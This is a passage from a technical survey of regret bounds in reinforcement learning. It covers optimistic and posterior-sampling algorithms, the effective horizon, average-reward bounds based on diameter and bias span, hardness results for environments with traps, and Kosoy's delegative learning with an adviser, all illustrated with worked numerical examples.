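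The 2.8% leaves out constants and logarithms, which make the guarantee much weaker. Zhang and colleagues' bound has the fifth power of a logarithm under the square root. For a million episodes and a failure probability of 1%, that factor multiplies the 2.8% by about 3,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Azar and colleagues give their constants, but for the easier case where the probabilities are the same at every step. With the example's numbers, their bound exceeds the largest possible reward until nearly 70 billion episodes.

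The algorithm itself is much faster than that. In the example, with a million episodes planned, the simple bonus stays above the cap of 10 until the agent has tried an action about 35,000 times, but the variance-based bonus drops below it after about 300 tries. The theorems are best used to understand how regret grows with S, A, H and K, not to decide how many episodes to run.

In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) removed the logarithms from the main term. Earlier bonuses contain a fixed logarithm of K to keep every estimate optimistic in every episode at once. Zamir and colleagues let this logarithm shrink as visits accumulate, so some estimates fall below the true values. They show that a small shortfall at one step causes only a small shortfall at the step before, and that the total regret from these shortfalls is of the same order as the lower bound. They credit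 ChatGPT with helping to remove two logarithmic factors, one in H and one in S.

Their expected regret is of order √(SAH³K) plus H³S²A(log K)². In the example, the second term is about 300 million at a million episodes, thirty times the largest possible total reward. The constants in their bonus are so large that every estimate would stay at its cap for all million episodes, and the agent would learn nothing. They did not try to optimise these constants, so the result is about the rate and does not yet provide a better algorithm to run.

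All these bounds are for the worst environment of a given size, and many environments are easier. Zhang and colleagues show that their algorithm's regret is at most of order √(SAHK·var) + SAH², up to logarithms, where "var" measures how random the environment is. If the environment is deterministic, var is zero and only SAH² remains, which is 8,000 in the example, or 0.08% of the largest possible reward over a million episodes. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) proves, with a lower bound, that this kind of dependence on the variance is the best possible up to logarithms. Environments are also easier when the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) explains that bounds that use this margin eventually grow much more slowly than √K.

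### Computing time

UCBVI runs one value iteration per episode, which takes about S²AH operations. In the example, this is 16,000 operations per episode and 16 billion over a million episodes, or about 16 seconds on a computer that does a billion operations a second. Replanning only when a count reaches a power of two reduces the number of plans from a million to at most 800 × 20 = 16,000, and the time to about a quarter of a second. Both versions are computationally efficient in the sense defined earlier if the description of the environment lists its states one by one.

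Planning becomes the bottleneck when each plan takes a lot of computation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives an algorithm that keeps regret of order √K, up to logarithmic factors. If K is known in advance, it calls a planner only about H·log log K times. This number doesn't depend on S or A, and in the example it is at most a few dozen, ignoring constants. However, the planner must solve a slightly harder problem than usual, because the objective includes an extra term that rewards exploration.

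### Posterior sampling

In posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), the agent starts with a prior over MDPs. Before each episode, it updates the prior on everything it has seen, draws one MDP from the posterior, computes the best policy for that MDP, and follows that policy until the episode ends. This sampling lets the agent explore without bonuses. Strens proposed the method in 2000, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) proved a regret bound for it in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*.

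Suppose each workshop episode starts with a Worn machine and lasts three days, and the prior gives even odds that the repair kit works or is useless. Until the agent has tried the kit, it has a 50% chance in each episode of drawing the environment in which the kit works, and it tries the kit only if it draws that environment.

If the kit works, the agent runs the machine for one episode on average before trying the kit, which gives it a regret of 3.5. If the kit is useless, the agent eventually wastes two days of one episode on it, because it sticks to its policy until the episode ends, and its regret is 2. An optimistic agent that also replans only between episodes would try the kit at once, so its regret would be 0 if the kit works and 2 if it is useless.

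PSRL's proof uses a symmetry instead of optimism. Given the history, the true MDP and the sampled one have the same probability distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret of an episode therefore equals the expected difference between the policy's value in the sampled MDP and its value in the true one. As with UCBVI, that difference is large only if the agent visits state-action pairs it knows little about.

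The bound is of order HS√(AHK), up to logarithms, when the probabilities are the same at every step. In the example, this is about 13% of the largest possible reward after a million episodes, compared with 0.9% for the main term of the UCBVI bound. The 13% figure bounds Bayesian regret, so it holds on average over the prior. Osband and colleagues extend the bound to any single MDP with positive prior probability, but a continuous prior over transition probabilities gives every MDP probability zero.

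The practical case for PSRL rests on simulations in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016), where it dramatically outperformed UCRL2. Osband and colleagues had already suggested why. Tractable optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 bound the error for each state and action separately, so they allow for the worst error everywhere at once, which is very unlikely. PSRL draws one plausible environment and solves only that one. However, it depends on restarts, because without them the policy for a wrongly guessed environment can lead the agent into a trap.

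### The combination lock

Neither method explores by acting at random. A chain of H positions that works like a combination lock shows why this matters. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward, and the other sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The only reward is 1 for the last correct action.

An agent that picks actions by coin toss opens the lock with probability 2^(−H) per episode, so it needs about 2^H episodes on average, which is about 1,000 for H = 10 and about 10^15 for H = 50. Algorithms that usually take the action with the highest estimated value, and sometimes a random one, have the same problem, because until they find the reward, their estimates give no basis for choosing one action over another.

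An optimistic agent in a deterministic environment needs to make each wrong move only once. After that it knows the move is wrong, goes back to the furthest position it has reached and tries the other action there. It returns there because backward induction passes the high value of an untried action back to every earlier position. R-MAX, an optimistic algorithm from 2002, needs at most SAH steps in any deterministic MDP, which is about 100 episodes for the lock with H = 50. The agent can search this way because it sees its position after every action. In the password game, where it gets no feedback until it has typed the whole string, no exploration method avoids an exponential search.

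### Why random exploration often works anyway

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent policies or values, mostly explores at random. Two standard algorithms are PPO, which adjusts a randomised policy directly, and DQN, which learns the values of actions and sometimes takes random actions. If most environments were like the combination lock, both would usually fail.

To find out why they often don't, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed complete tables of states and transitions for 155 deterministic environments. These came from Atari games, the Procgen game collection and the MiniGrid gridworlds, sometimes with shortened episodes. The largest had tens of millions of states. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of the 155, and DQN did so in 117.

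Laidlaw and colleagues also used the tables to compute the random policy's values, which are the rewards the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts at random for the rest of the episode. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest value is optimal. PPO solved 80 of these 104, but only 15 of the other 51.

The three-day workshop has the same property. When the machine is Worn and two days are left, repairing it and then acting at random earns 2 on average, while running it and then acting at random earns 1.5. The best policy also repairs the machine in this situation. An agent can estimate these averages from random play alone.

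Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step of the episode, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random play, and repeats this m times per sequence. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the best average and moves on to the next step. In total this takes

$$H^2A^k m=H^2A^{E},\qquad E=k+\log_A m$$

environment steps. The effective horizon is the smallest E for which GORP finds an optimal policy with probability at least one half. In the combination lock, the random policy's values do favour the right action, but the difference is so tiny that m has to be about 2^H, so E is about H. If every optimal action earns an immediate reward of 1 and other actions earn nothing, E barely depends on H.

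For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, the effective horizon E is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of 50² × 3^10.2, or about 180 million steps. The worst-case bound for an environment with 50 steps and three actions is about 10^25 steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The effective horizon therefore removes most of the gap between theory and practice in this game, but its bound is still more than a hundred times what either algorithm needed.

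Laidlaw and colleagues compared several bounds with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed in each environment. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the bound orders the environments correctly by difficulty, and the typical error is the median factor by which the bound was off.

| Bound on the number of steps | Rank correlation (PPO / DQN) | Typical error (PPO / DQN) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, about H·A^H/2 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 7 × 10^10 / 5 × 10^10 |
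| Optimistic exploration, SAH | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 |
| Effective horizon, H²A^E | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 |

The bound for optimistic exploration is closest in size but barely predicts which environments are hard. The effective horizon predicts how environments rank in difficulty about as well as PPO's results predict DQN's ranking. With the best cutoff, it also correctly predicts whether each algorithm will succeed for 86% of the environments, while always guessing success would be right for 61% with PPO and 75% with DQN. It is worse at predicting how much adding intermediate rewards speeds up learning, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure, based only on rewards within a fixed number of steps, has correlations of 0.70 for DQN but 0.20 for PPO.

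This explains success after the fact but doesn't guarantee it in advance, because computing the effective horizon requires the full table of the environment. It also leaves out generalisation, the use of experience from one state in similar ones, which is a large part of the reason for using neural networks. The environments are all popular benchmarks, which researchers may prefer partly because existing algorithms make progress on them.

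*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) then tested the idea in stochastic versions of the same 155 environments, where each step has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of these, following the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best possible return.

GORP doesn't work there because the agent can't reliably return to the same state and average over several attempts. Its replacement, SQIRL, fits a neural network to the results of random play and then applies a few steps of value iteration. SQIRL matched PPO and DQN in 85% of the environments that both of them solved, and it solved none in which both failed. This supports the explanation, although the test has the same lead author and uses variants of the same games. PPO or DQN also solved some environments that SQIRL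 did not, so a short effective horizon can't be the only reason random exploration works.

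## One continuing run without restarts

If the environment never restarts, the agent has to recover from every bad experiment through its own actions. The theorems for this setting assume that it always can, and their regret bounds depend on how long recovery may take. S is still the number of states and A the number of actions, but T is now the number of steps in a single run.

### Average reward and bias

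Without a last day or a discount factor, total reward grows without limit, so theorists compare long-run averages. A policy's gain is the average reward per step that it earns in the long run, and ρ* is the highest gain of any policy. In the workshop, the best policy runs a Good machine and repairs a Worn one. The machine is then Good on two days out of three, so ρ* is two thirds of 4, or about 2.67 a day. The average-reward regret is

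$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=T\rho^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t.$$

The best policy's total reward over T steps depends on the starting state, so it is not exactly Tρ*. The bias of a state, h*(s), is the total reward that the best policy collects from that state in excess of ρ* per step. In the workshop, Good has a bias 2.67 higher than Worn, because repairing a Worn machine costs an average day's earnings. The bias span, sp(h*), is the highest bias minus the lowest. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) shows that the best expected total over T steps differs from Tρ* by at most the span, so using Tρ* as the benchmark changes the regret by at most a constant.

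### Diameter, and why the span can be much smaller

An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from every state to every other. Its diameter D is the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, when the agent takes the fastest route:

$$D=\max_{s\ne s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{steps from }s\text{ to }s'\big].$$

The workshop has diameter 2, because a Good machine takes two days of running to wear out on average, while a repair takes one.

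If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is at most D. An agent in a worse state can travel to a better one in at most D steps on average, so it misses at most D in rewards on average along the way. The values of the two states therefore differ by at most D.

The span can be far smaller than D. Suppose a Worn machine has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming on each day it runs, and a jammed machine earns nothing until a one-day repair makes it Good. An agent trying to reach the jammed state would need about a million days, so D is about a million. But the best policy never runs a Worn machine, and a jammed machine is worth as much as a Worn one, so the span is still 2.67. A regret bound that contains D therefore depends on the million days it takes to reach a state the agent never needs to visit.

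The span also stays finite in weakly communicating MDPs. These may contain states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does, as long as it can travel between any two of the remaining states. For example, a new machine might have a protective film that comes off on the first day. No policy leads back to the wrapped machine, so D is infinite, but the film has no effect on later earnings. Like a finite D, weak communication rules out traps.

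When there are no traps, forgiving regret, which takes past mistakes as given, is nearly as strong as strict regret. In *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) study a discounted version that compares each reward with the best the agent could expect from its current state. They show that when the discount factor is 1 − 1/T, the average-reward regret exceeds this forgiving regret by at most twice the span.

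### UCRL2

The standard algorithm for communicating MDPs is UCRL2, from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Like UCBVI, it is optimistic, but it puts the optimism into a choice of model and adds no explicit bonus. It works in phases, which the paper calls episodes although nothing restarts. In each phase it does the following:

1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from everything it has seen.
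2. It forms the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given those estimates.
3. It finds a policy that would have nearly the highest possible gain if the most favourable MDP in the set were the true one.
4. It follows that policy until, for some state and action, the number of tries in this phase equals the number in all earlier phases together. (One try is enough if there were none before.)

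At step t, an MDP is plausible if its transition probabilities $\tilde p$ are close to the estimates $\hat p$ for every state and action,

$$\sum_{s'}\big|\tilde p(s'|s,a)-\hat p(s'|s,a)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{N(s,a)}},$$

and its rewards satisfy a similar condition. N(s,a) is the number of earlier tries, and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

The set contains infinitely many MDPs, so the agent can't plan for each one separately. Extended value iteration avoids this by treating the choice of model as part of the action. Each sweep computes

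$$u_{i+1}(s)=\max_a\Big\{\tilde r(s,a)+\max_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,u_i(s')\Big\},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the highest plausible reward and p ranges over the plausible transition probabilities. The inner maximum is easy to compute. The algorithm moves as much probability as it may to the most valuable next state and takes it from the least valuable ones. Suppose the estimates give a running Good machine even odds of staying Good, and the plausible probabilities may differ from them by 0.2 in total. The algorithm then assumes a 60% chance of Good and 40% of Worn. A sweep takes on the order of S²A operations, as in ordinary value iteration, and the sweeps stop when every state's value is rising by nearly the same amount. That amount is the optimistic gain.

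Waiting for a count to double before changing policy matters more here than it did with restarts, because an agent that changed its policy at every step might keep setting out for distant states and never arrive. In the proof, each change of policy can add up to D to the regret. The doubling rule limits the number of phases to SA·log₂(8T/SA). With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at most about 600 phases in two billion steps.

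UCRL2 needs every state to be reachable. If the list of states includes one that no action leads to, the algorithm assumes that this state gives the maximum reward and that every action has a tiny chance of reaching it. It never rules out this possibility, so it can fail to find the best policy.

### Upper and lower bounds

With probability at least 1 − δ, Jaksch and colleagues show, the regret of UCRL2 satisfies

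$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\;\le\;34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$$

for every communicating MDP and every T above 1. The agent needs to know S and A but not D. The earlier algorithms E3 and R-MAX needed a mixing time as input, meaning the number of steps until the best policy's average reward settles near its gain.

The rate comes from multiplying the error in the model's probabilities by the range of its values. After N tries of an action, the error is of order √(S/N). The range is at most D because the plausible set includes the true environment, so an agent in the optimistic model can travel between states at least as fast as in the true one. Each step therefore loses about D√(S/N), and adding up these losses in the same way as UCBVI's bonuses gives about DS√(AT).

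No algorithm can do better than order √(DSAT) in the worst case. Jaksch and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the agent alternates between poor states with reward 0 and rich states with reward 1. Every useful action in a poor state leads to a rich one with probability 4/D, except one, whose probability is slightly higher. Finding it is like finding the best of roughly SA arms in a bandit. In T steps, the agent moves between poor and rich states about T/D times, and each move is worth on the order of D in reward, so the regret is of order D·√(SA·T/D) = √(DSAT).

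### An example: two billion steps

Take D = 20, S = 10, A = 2 and δ = 0.05. Total reward can't exceed T, so the upper bound guarantees nothing until

$$34\cdot 20\cdot 10\,\sqrt{2T\log(20T)}\;<\;T,$$

which happens at about T = 2.27 billion. At one step per second this takes 72 years, though a simulator that runs a million steps per second gets there in 38 minutes. An average loss below 0.1 per step takes about 270 billion steps. If the best policy earns only 0.5 per step, the agent can't lose more than that anyway, and the bound is informative only after nearly 10 billion steps.

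Like UCBVI, UCRL2 starts to learn long before its bound is informative. At step one million, its plausible set excludes some transition probabilities for any action the agent has tried more than about 640 times in a given state. With 20 pairs of states and actions, reaching that count for every pair takes about 13,000 tries.

Zamir and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an environment in which its average loss is at least 1/4 per step until step DSA/32. In the example, that rules out success in the first 12 steps. The two theorems are therefore compatible with the problem needing anywhere from a dozen steps to two billion.

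The formula is more useful for comparisons. Doubling D or S roughly quadruples the wait, while doubling A roughly doubles it. Even for these comparisons, a user needs an upper limit on D to evaluate the bound, although the algorithm runs without one.

Better rates would close only a small part of the gap between the upper and lower bounds. The published lower bound has the constant 0.015 and requires at least 10 actions. With A = 10 and a trillion steps, the upper bound is about 177,000 times the lower bound. The constants account for a factor of about 2,270, the logarithm for 5.5, and the difference between DS√(AT) and √(DSAT) for only 14. Most later work has focused on that factor of 14 and on replacing D with the span.

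### From the diameter to the span

The best possible worst-case rate in terms of the span is √(sp(h*)·SAT). The table lists the main algorithms and the number of steps each needs before its bound reaches this rate. The step counts come from formulas that Zamir and colleagues collected or proved, with S = 10, A = 2 and a span of 5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Main term of the bound | Needs to know the span? | Tractable? | Steps to optimal rate |
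|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGAL (2009) | sp(h*)·S√(AT) | yes | no | never |
| UCRL2 (2010) | DS√(AT) | no | yes | never |
| SCAL (2018) | sp(h*)·S√(AT) | yes | yes | never |
| EBF (2019) | √(sp(h*)·SAT) | yes | no | 10¹⁵ |
| PMEVI-DT (2024) | √(sp(h*)·SAT) | no | yes | 10⁵³ |
| FOCUS (2026), span known | √(sp(h*)·SAT) | yes | yes | 10,000 |
| FOCUS (2026), span unknown | √(sp(h*)·SAT) | no | yes | 50,000 |

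REGAL, by Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari, chooses the model with the highest gain minus a penalty proportional to its span. This choice is hard to compute because the span depends on the whole model, whereas extended value iteration adjusts each state and action separately. The penalty also depends on how long the coming phase will last, which the agent doesn't know. Bartlett and Tewari proposed a version that uses a guess of this length, but Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) found a mistake in its regret bound in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*.

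SCAL made the computation tractable with span clipping. After each sweep of value iteration, it caps every value at the smallest value plus the known limit on the span. EBF reached the optimal rate by estimating differences in bias from the data and discarding models that contradict those estimates, but it has no efficient way to search the remaining models.

Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first algorithm that achieves the optimal regret rate in polynomial time without prior knowledge of the span of the bias. The algorithm, PMEVI-DT, estimates the bias from data and then runs a modified version of extended value iteration. It projects the values after each sweep into the region that the estimates allow, and it limits how much an optimistic choice of transition probabilities can raise a value. With UCRL2's plausible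 sets, its running time is of order DS³AT.

This settled the theoretical question, but the bound has a second term of order sp(h*)·S^(5/2)·A^(3/2)·T^(9/20), which grows almost as fast as √T. The bound is therefore minimax optimal only in the limit of very large T. In the example, again without constants and logarithms, PMEVI-DT's bound is larger than UCRL2's until about 10²⁴ steps, which is longer than anyone will run an agent.

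FOCUS, from Zamir and colleagues, is simpler and has better theoretical guarantees. It replaces extended value iteration with a variance-based bonus and span clipping, much like an adaptation of UCBVI to a run without restarts. Whenever a count reaches a power of two, it runs value iteration until the values converge. Earlier algorithms of this type did a single sweep per step, so their estimates stayed too high long after the data had ruled them out. If the span is unknown, FOCUS sets the clipping limit to √(T/(S³A)), which exceeds any fixed span once T is large enough. It requires T as an input, and its running time is of order S³A²T.

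If the agent knows the span, FOCUS also has lower regret in easy environments. In a deterministic environment, its regret is of order sp(h*)·SA, which is 100 in the example, and hardly grows with T.

### The cost of not knowing the span

The difference between the two FOCUS rows is mostly unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues show this using two environments, here called Keep and Eject, each with a front room and a back room. Staying in the front room earns a reward of 1/2 per step. Trying the door to the back room earns no reward and succeeds with probability 1/B. Choosing to stay in the back room earns a reward of 1, after which the agent remains there in Keep but returns to the front room in Eject. The span is B in Keep and 1/2 in Eject.

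An agent with low regret in Keep has to try the door until it opens, which takes about B tries on average. In Eject, an agent that does the same loses about B/2 in total, or 500 if B is 1,000. An agent that knows the span is at most 1/2 can rule out Keep, so it never needs to try the door.

Zamir and colleagues turn this into a general bound by letting B grow in proportion to √T. They conclude that an algorithm with the optimal rate and no knowledge of the span must have an additional regret term that grows at least as fast as the square of the span. FOCUS, which uses knowledge of the span, has an additional term that grows only linearly with it. By contrast, knowing the span does not improve the best sample complexity when the agent learns from a simulator that can start in any state. Such knowledge does matter in some bandits with hidden states, where *Learning in Markovian bandits with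 non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) obtains logarithmic regret only when the agent knows a bound on the span.

### Logarithmic regret in a fixed environment

The √T rates describe the worst environment for each T. In any one communicating MDP M, regret can eventually grow much more slowly. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) shows that if an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T in every environment of a class containing M, then its regret in M is at least about K(M)·log T for large T. Here K(M) measures how much regret an agent must incur to rule out environments that look like M but have different best policies. Boone then gave an algorithm that matches this bound, including the constant.

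Boone and Maillard prove that computing K(M) is hard for a class of problems that contains NP and is probably larger. Boone's algorithm estimates K(M) and explores accordingly, so there is little reason to expect it to run quickly in general. The guarantee is also asymptotic, with no limit on how long the agent may take to reach the logarithmic rate.

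## Irreversible actions and asking for help

UCRL2's regret bound grows with the environment's diameter. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing in an environment that contains one. No algorithm can fix this in general, because an agent can't always recognize a trap before entering it. The theorems that cover traps therefore assume the agent has something extra, such as an adviser it can ask or a list of actions it knows to be safe.

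### Two doors

The earlier pair of environments with swapped actions is like a choice between two doors. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to 0 forever. The good door is on the left in the first environment and on the right in the second.

The agent has seen nothing before it chooses, so it picks the left door with the same probability p in both environments. Over the next T steps its expected loss is (1−p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. These losses add up to T, so every policy loses at least half the attainable reward in at least one of the two environments, regardless of how much the agent can compute or how long it runs.

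The result is worse with more doors. Suppose there are ten doors and only one is good, but it could be any of them. The agent must give at least one door a probability of at most 10%, and if that door is the good one, the agent loses at least 90% of the reward on average. A similar problem arises with ten two-way forks in a row, each with one fatal turn. Any of the 1,024 possible routes could be the safe one, and the agent takes at least one of them with probability at most 1 in 1,024. If that route is the safe one, this is also the agent's chance of surviving.

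The proof requires the two environments to look the same until the agent commits to a door. If the agent could spend one step reading a sign that identifies the good door, its regret would be 1 in both environments, and the class would be learnable even though both contain a trap. The traps that prevent learning are those the agent can identify only by risking falling into them.

Very slow recovery is nearly as bad as no recovery. Suppose the bad room has an exit that opens with probability one in ten million per step. The room is no longer a trap, and the theorem for UCRL2 applies. But over a run of a million steps, an agent that picks the wrong door has less than a 10% chance of getting out.

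### Why restarts and posterior sampling hide the problem

If the agent returns to the two doors every 100 steps, it can try the left one in the first episode and know from then on which door is right. Its total regret is at most 100, however many episodes follow. Even without restarts, forgiving regret leaves out the lasting loss from choosing the wrong door, because it takes past mistakes as given and an agent behind that door incurs no further regret.

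Algorithms designed for these settings can do very badly in a single run with traps. Suppose a machine earns 1 a day and has a lever that nobody has pulled. The agent believes there is a 1% chance that the lever permanently doubles the machine's earnings and a 99% chance that it destroys the machine. Over a long run, pulling the lever earns an expected 0.02 a day, and leaving it alone earns 1 a day, so the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls it.

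An optimistic agent pulls the lever on the first day. PSRL acts on one hypothesis at a time, drawn from its posterior, and has a 1% chance of drawing the favourable one in each interval. It learns nothing new until it pulls the lever, so this chance stays at 1%. The probability that it has pulled the lever is 63% by the hundredth interval and 99.996% by the thousandth. Pulling the lever would be sensible with restarts, because the agent would lose only one episode if the machine were destroyed but would benefit in all later episodes if the machine improved.

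### The Bayes-optimal policy is hard to find

With a prior, the best policy is well defined even when no policy has low regret. This policy is easy to find in the lever example, but finding it is NP-hard when there are many hypotheses, even if each one is a deterministic MDP with visible states and the agent has the full list of hypotheses.

The proof turns a satisfiability problem with n variables and m clauses into a corridor with n rooms. In each room the agent chooses True or False for one variable. There are m equally likely hypotheses, one for each clause. Under a given hypothesis, a choice that makes its clause true takes the agent to Heaven, where the reward is 1 forever. Any other choice takes it to the next room or, from the last room, to Hell, where the reward is 0 forever.

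An agent still in the corridor knows only that none of its choices so far has worked. It sees the same thing under every remaining hypothesis, so it cannot use what it sees to adapt its choices. A deterministic policy is therefore a list of n choices, which assigns a truth value to each variable. The policy reaches Heaven under exactly those hypotheses whose clauses this assignment satisfies.

If the four clauses are "x or y", "x or not-y", "not-x or y" and "not-x or not-y", every setting of x and y makes three true and one false, so the Bayes-optimal agent reaches Heaven with probability 75%. If one setting made every clause true, that probability would be 100%. A polynomial-time method for finding the best policy would therefore solve satisfiability, as with the clause environment.

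Approximation is also hard. If no setting satisfies a list, every policy again has a success probability of at most 1 − 1/m, where m equals the number of hypotheses, N. So an algorithm that always came within, say, 1/(2N) of the best possible average reward over a long run would also solve satisfiability.

A theorem by Johan Håstad makes the result much stronger. When every clause has exactly three variables, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists where all the clauses can be true together from lists where at most slightly more than 7/8 of them can. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a loss clearly below 1/8 of the reward compared with the Bayes-optimal policy, unless P = NP (or NP = RP, if the algorithm may use randomness). An agent can achieve a loss of 1/8 in these corridors by choosing at random, since this makes each clause true with probability 7/8.

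The corridor also shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a hypothesis class is learnable. Under each hypothesis, some policy reaches Heaven, but a single policy reaches it under all of them only if one assignment of the variables makes every clause true. The class is therefore learnable exactly when the clauses are satisfiable.

The difficulty comes from the number of hypotheses. If all N hypotheses are deterministic, the agent's knowledge is the set of hypotheses it has not yet ruled out, and there are at most 2^N such sets. Value iteration over every pair of a state and such a set finds the exact Bayes-optimal policy. This is easy with ten hypotheses, which give at most 1,024 sets, but a hundred hypotheses give up to about 10^30. The hardness result also covers only the worst case, so priors with a helpful structure may still have fast algorithms.

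This depends on traps. If a door led from Hell back to the first room, the agent could choose True in every room and, if that failed, go back and choose False in every room. Every clause contains either a plain variable or a negated one, so one of the two attempts must succeed. The agent would lose only the time for two walks down the corridor, which is negligible over a long run. More generally, PSRL runs in polynomial time on an explicit list of small MDPs, and without traps its average reward approaches that of the Bayes-optimal policy as the horizon grows.

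### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy avoids the impossibility by letting the agent choose, at each step, whether to act itself or delegate the decision to an adviser. If it delegates, the adviser's action affects the environment as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees what the adviser did.

The adviser has to meet two conditions:

- It never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run. In particular, it never enters a trap.
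- In every state, it takes some action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε.

Kosoy calls such an adviser "ε-sane". It can still be a poor guide to earning reward. In a bandit, where every action is safe, an adviser that picks arms at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/A. An agent that always delegated to it would earn no more than a random player.

The agent has a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the adviser behaves, and the rewards of the states are known. The agent divides time into intervals of L steps and does the following:

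1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior, as in PSRL.
2. At each step it considers the action that is best under the drawn hypothesis. If the adviser would take this action with positive probability under every remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates the posterior on the new state and, if it delegated, on the adviser's action.
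4. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis partway through an interval, then for the rest of that interval it takes any action that passes the test in step 2, and delegates when no action passes.

The test works because a sane adviser takes only safe actions. Any action the adviser might take under a hypothesis is therefore safe if that hypothesis is true. An action that passes the test under all the remaining hypotheses is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them. In the example with two doors, the agent delegates once, sees which door the adviser opens, and never needs help again.

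Suppose the adviser in the workshop example is less decisive. The machine is Worn, and the repair kit is equally likely to be one that works or one that wrecks the machine for good. If the kit works, the adviser repairs a Worn machine on 10% of days and runs it on the others. If the kit is destructive, the adviser never uses it.

When the agent draws the hypothesis that the kit is destructive, it runs the machine without asking, because the adviser might do that in either case. When it draws the hypothesis that the kit works, it plans to repair the machine, so it delegates to the adviser. If the adviser makes the repair, the agent learns that the kit works. Each time the adviser runs the machine instead, the odds that the kit works are multiplied by 0.9. With η = 0.01, the agent discards that hypothesis after 44 such days and runs the Worn machine from then on. If the kit does work, the agent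 has about a 1% chance of making this mistake and never repairing the machine.

The agent accepts this risk in return for needing help less and less often. When it delegates because an action fails the test, there is a probability of at least η that the adviser never takes that action, and a probability of at least η that the adviser takes it with probability above ε. Kosoy shows that watching the adviser therefore yields, on average, information of at least order ηε per delegation. Since the agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

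### What the bound amounts to

Kosoy bounds the normalised regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, by a constant times

$$\eta N+\frac{\bar t}{L}+\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)L\ln N}{\eta}}+\frac{(1-\gamma)L\ln N}{\eta^2}\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+A\Big).$$

The term ηN accounts for the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis. t̄ measures the reward the agent can lose through a non-fatal mistake, averaged over the hypotheses, and is closely related to the bias span. It is divided by L because the agent may end each interval in a poor state, and this happens less often when intervals are longer. The square root comes from the agent following wrong hypotheses while it learns about them. The last term is the reward lost through delegation, since the adviser may choose badly.

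A smaller η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but also makes it delegate more. If η shrinks like (1−γ)^(1/4) and L grows like (1−γ)^(−1/4), the whole bound shrinks at the (1−γ)^(1/4) rate given earlier. With a fixed η, the agent would keep a fixed chance of a permanent mistake, and its regret would grow in proportion to the horizon.

To get a bound that holds under each hypothesis separately, Kosoy multiplies the average by N, which gives

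$$\mathrm{Reg}\;\le\;C\Big[N^6\ln N\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+A\Big)(\bar t+1)(1-\gamma)\Big]^{1/4}.$$

Take 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ + 1 = 10. The theorem doesn't specify the constant C, so set it to 1. Everything in the brackets except 1−γ then multiplies to

$$10^6\times 2.30\times 14\times 10\approx 3.2\times10^8.$$

For a regret of 0.1, the bracket has to equal 0.0001, so 1−γ must be about 3 × 10^−13, which gives an effective horizon of 3.2 trillion steps. At one step per second that is about 100,000 years, though a system that takes a million steps per second would need 37 days.

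With the same numbers, Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations implies that, with probability at least 80%, the agent asks for help at most 5.7 million times. That is at most about one request per 560,000 steps of the effective horizon, or roughly one a week at one step per second.

Most of the 3.2 trillion steps come from requiring a guarantee under each hypothesis. If an average regret of 0.1 over the ten hypotheses is enough, the same calculation gives 320 million steps, or about ten years at one step per second. The factor N⁶ also grows quickly. Suppose the agent has 20 actions in different states that might each be safe or fatal, independently of the others. That makes about a million hypotheses, and with the other numbers unchanged, the guarantee under each of them takes about 10^43 steps.

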